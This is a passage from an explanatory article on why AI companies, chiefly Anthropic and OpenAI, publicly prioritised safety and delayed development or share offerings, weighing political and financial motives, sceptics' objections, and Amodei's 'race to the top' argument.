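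The laboratories also faced pressure from people other than their rivals. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity, and the midterm elections were less than two months away. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. Under that pressure, several companies might have made similar statements in the same week without influencing one another.

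Financial motives also make the essays harder to interpret. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay. It went public on 19 November and, according to UA.News, raised 81.3 billion dollars, the most of any company in history. Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. A reputation for caution could help to attract investors who worry about accidents or regulation. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's own offering suggests that he was not motivated by money. He said that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better in private ownership.

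Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay, though a single morning's price can have many causes. If investors do reward such delays, a delay is weaker evidence of good intentions, because a company that cared only about its share price would announce one too. Laboratories would also lose less by showing restraint than the usual models of a race assume, which should make restraint more common whatever the motive.

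### Sceptical and hopeful readings

The sceptics disagree with one another. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes interpretations of the first essay that range from marketing before a share sale to a measure far too weak for the danger. Jensen Huang suggested that the warnings were part of a coordinated campaign and called them irresponsible. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that laboratories use and sells more of them if nobody slows down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, feared that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would keep others out.

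Senator Bernie Sanders made the opposite objection, that voluntary standards are not enough and the world needs binding international rules. Amodei, who has done the most to get companies to act voluntarily, partly agrees. He wrote in his second essay that only legislation can ensure that all companies comply.

Amodei's hope for voluntary action rests on what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safer practice and others copy it. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this is true, the message works because a rival learns that it is losing good employees through carelessness, without having to trust Anthropic.

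The only evidence for this is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz doubts part of it because candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its practices to fit in, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much the practices matter. His more basic objection is that Anthropic leads other companies on safety by staying at the front, which also makes them develop faster. Amodei concedes that there is a tension and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

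The use of outside evaluators fits his theory best, since OpenAI copied that practice within hours and began to let outsiders in. An early test of his theory for slower development will come in January. If Anthropic then extends its delay while Google and OpenAI train their next models at full speed, it will learn what it loses by setting an example that nobody follows.
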